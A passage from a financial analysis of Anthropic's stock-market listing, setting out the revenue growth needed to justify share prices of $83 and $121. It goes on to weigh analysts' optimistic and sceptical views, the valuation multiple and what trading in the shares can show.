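The next table repeats the calculation for a lower return and for the share price on 3 December.

| Share price | Return wanted | Revenue needed in year ten | Yearly growth after $82 billion | Yearly growth after $193 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | 5% | $327 billion | 17% | 6% |
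| $83 | 10% | $521 billion | 23% | 12% |
| $121 | 5% | $477 billion | 22% | 11% |
| $121 | 10% | $759 billion | 28% | 16% |

Cape Fear Advisors' results imply that revenue grew by about 18% a year in Alphabet's best decade and about 24% a year in Amazon's. After a slow first year, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow nearly as fast as Amazon's did for an investor who paid $83 to earn 10%, and faster than Amazon's for one who paid $121. After a fast first year, growth slower than Alphabet's would be enough at either price.

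Anthropic's own forecast falls between the two cases. In August the company was projecting revenue of about $200 billion for 2028, according to ION Analytics. In the $193 billion case, it would come close to that level more than a year earlier. If revenue is $195 billion in 2028, it would have to grow about 13% a year for the next eight years to justify $83, or 18–19% a year to justify $121.

In October, when reports suggested a valuation of $2 trillion, Cape Fear Advisors ran their own version and calculated returns instead of growth. Assuming later growth matched Alphabet's best pace, the $82 billion case returned 2.2–4.5% a year, less than a government bond, and the $193 billion case returned 11.4–13.9%. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the same method gives about 5–7.5% and 14.5–17%. The lower price made the return in the $82 billion case tolerable, but the shares have since risen to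 $121, which puts the valuation above $2 trillion again.

The weakest assumption is the multiple of 7.5. Alphabet and Meta trade at such multiples because they keep a large share of their revenue as profit. Anthropic kept only about 8% in the third quarter, even before the donation charge. If, in ten years, competition is keeping Anthropic's margins low and investors pay only four times revenue, the annual growth needed to justify the $83 price rises from 23% to 32% in the slow case and from 12% to 20% in the fast case.

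### Optimists and sceptics

Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, counts 14 analysts who rate the shares a buy and three who rate them a hold, with an average price target of $131.09. That is only about 8% above the close on 3 December, so the shares had already made most of the gain these analysts expected.

The Irish Times reports that in June the economist Noah Smith considered about 20 times sales relatively conservative for a company growing by about 130% a quarter. Anthropic grew at little more than a third of that rate in the third quarter, yet investors paid a similar multiple at $83 a share. That price was 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, or 19 times if Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run-rate in October is right. Smith's argument was reasonable for the company he described, but it doesn't support the current price unless growth picks up again.

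Aswath Damodaran, who writes about how to value companies, sets out the cases for and against the company in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026). Optimists can point to the growing number of large customers and the long fall in compute costs as a share of revenue. Pessimists can answer that nobody has tested whether customers will keep paying for AI agents in a recession. Damodaran wrote this in October. Five days later, the amended filing showed compute costs rising again as a share of revenue, which weakened the optimists' point about costs.

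Other doubts concern the price more than the business. In *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, Armstrong (2026) calls Anthropic the fastest-growing company ever but stresses how much has to go right to justify that valuation. According to an August report on Euronext, the investor David Merkel thought Anthropic could reach $2 trillion but wondered whether it would stay there. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital told Fortune (2026) that getting close to a net profit was key to making the valuation palatable. But net profit is an awkward test for Anthropic because the loss on Amazon's notes grows when the share price rises.

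The research firm New Constructs went much further, saying in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If that estimate leaves out the money from the share sales, adding it gives about $262 billion, roughly the same as Anthropic's liquidity, which would mean the business itself is worth almost nothing after its obligations. That is possible if demand collapses while the compute contracts remain, but it is hard to defend as a central estimate for a company that roughly breaks even and grew by 47% in a quarter.

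### What the share price can show

The most recent trades set the share price, and only a small part of the company is available to trade. Anthropic and its shareholders sold 1,127 million shares in the IPO, or 8.4% of those legally outstanding. Moadel notes that lock-up agreements stop many other holders from selling for 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. If holders of the remaining 12.2 billion shares then sold a tenth of them, the number available to trade would roughly double. Moadel also lists a $75 million share sale by Anthropic's chief financial officer as a warning sign, but executives often sell some shares at an IPO to pay tax or diversify their savings.

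Some buyers give little weight to the accounts. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Many of them may buy simply because they like Claude. Index funds have to buy the shares in their index at any price. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, expects Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 to add to demand. Traders who expect this can buy early and push the price up before the funds buy.

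Pessimists have had less influence so far. Traders usually have to borrow a share to bet against it, which is difficult when few are available. The exchange operator CME plans to launch futures on Anthropic's shares on 21 December, which will give pessimists another way to bet against the company.

The share price is also not evidence that the figures in the filing are accurate. Investors took revenue, costs and commitments from the prospectus itself, so a high price shows only that they believed the figures. The swings since the listing don't reflect new information about Anthropic's finances either. The company's value rose by about $670 billion on the legal share count between the low of $73.85 and the high of $124.17, although it had published no new quarterly results.

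A high share price can still change the business, because it lets Anthropic pay for compute and staff with fewer new shares. Anthropic could raise $10 billion by issuing about 83 million shares at $121, compared with 120 million at $83. A long fall in the price would make its commitments harder to meet, at a time when lenders would probably be more cautious too.
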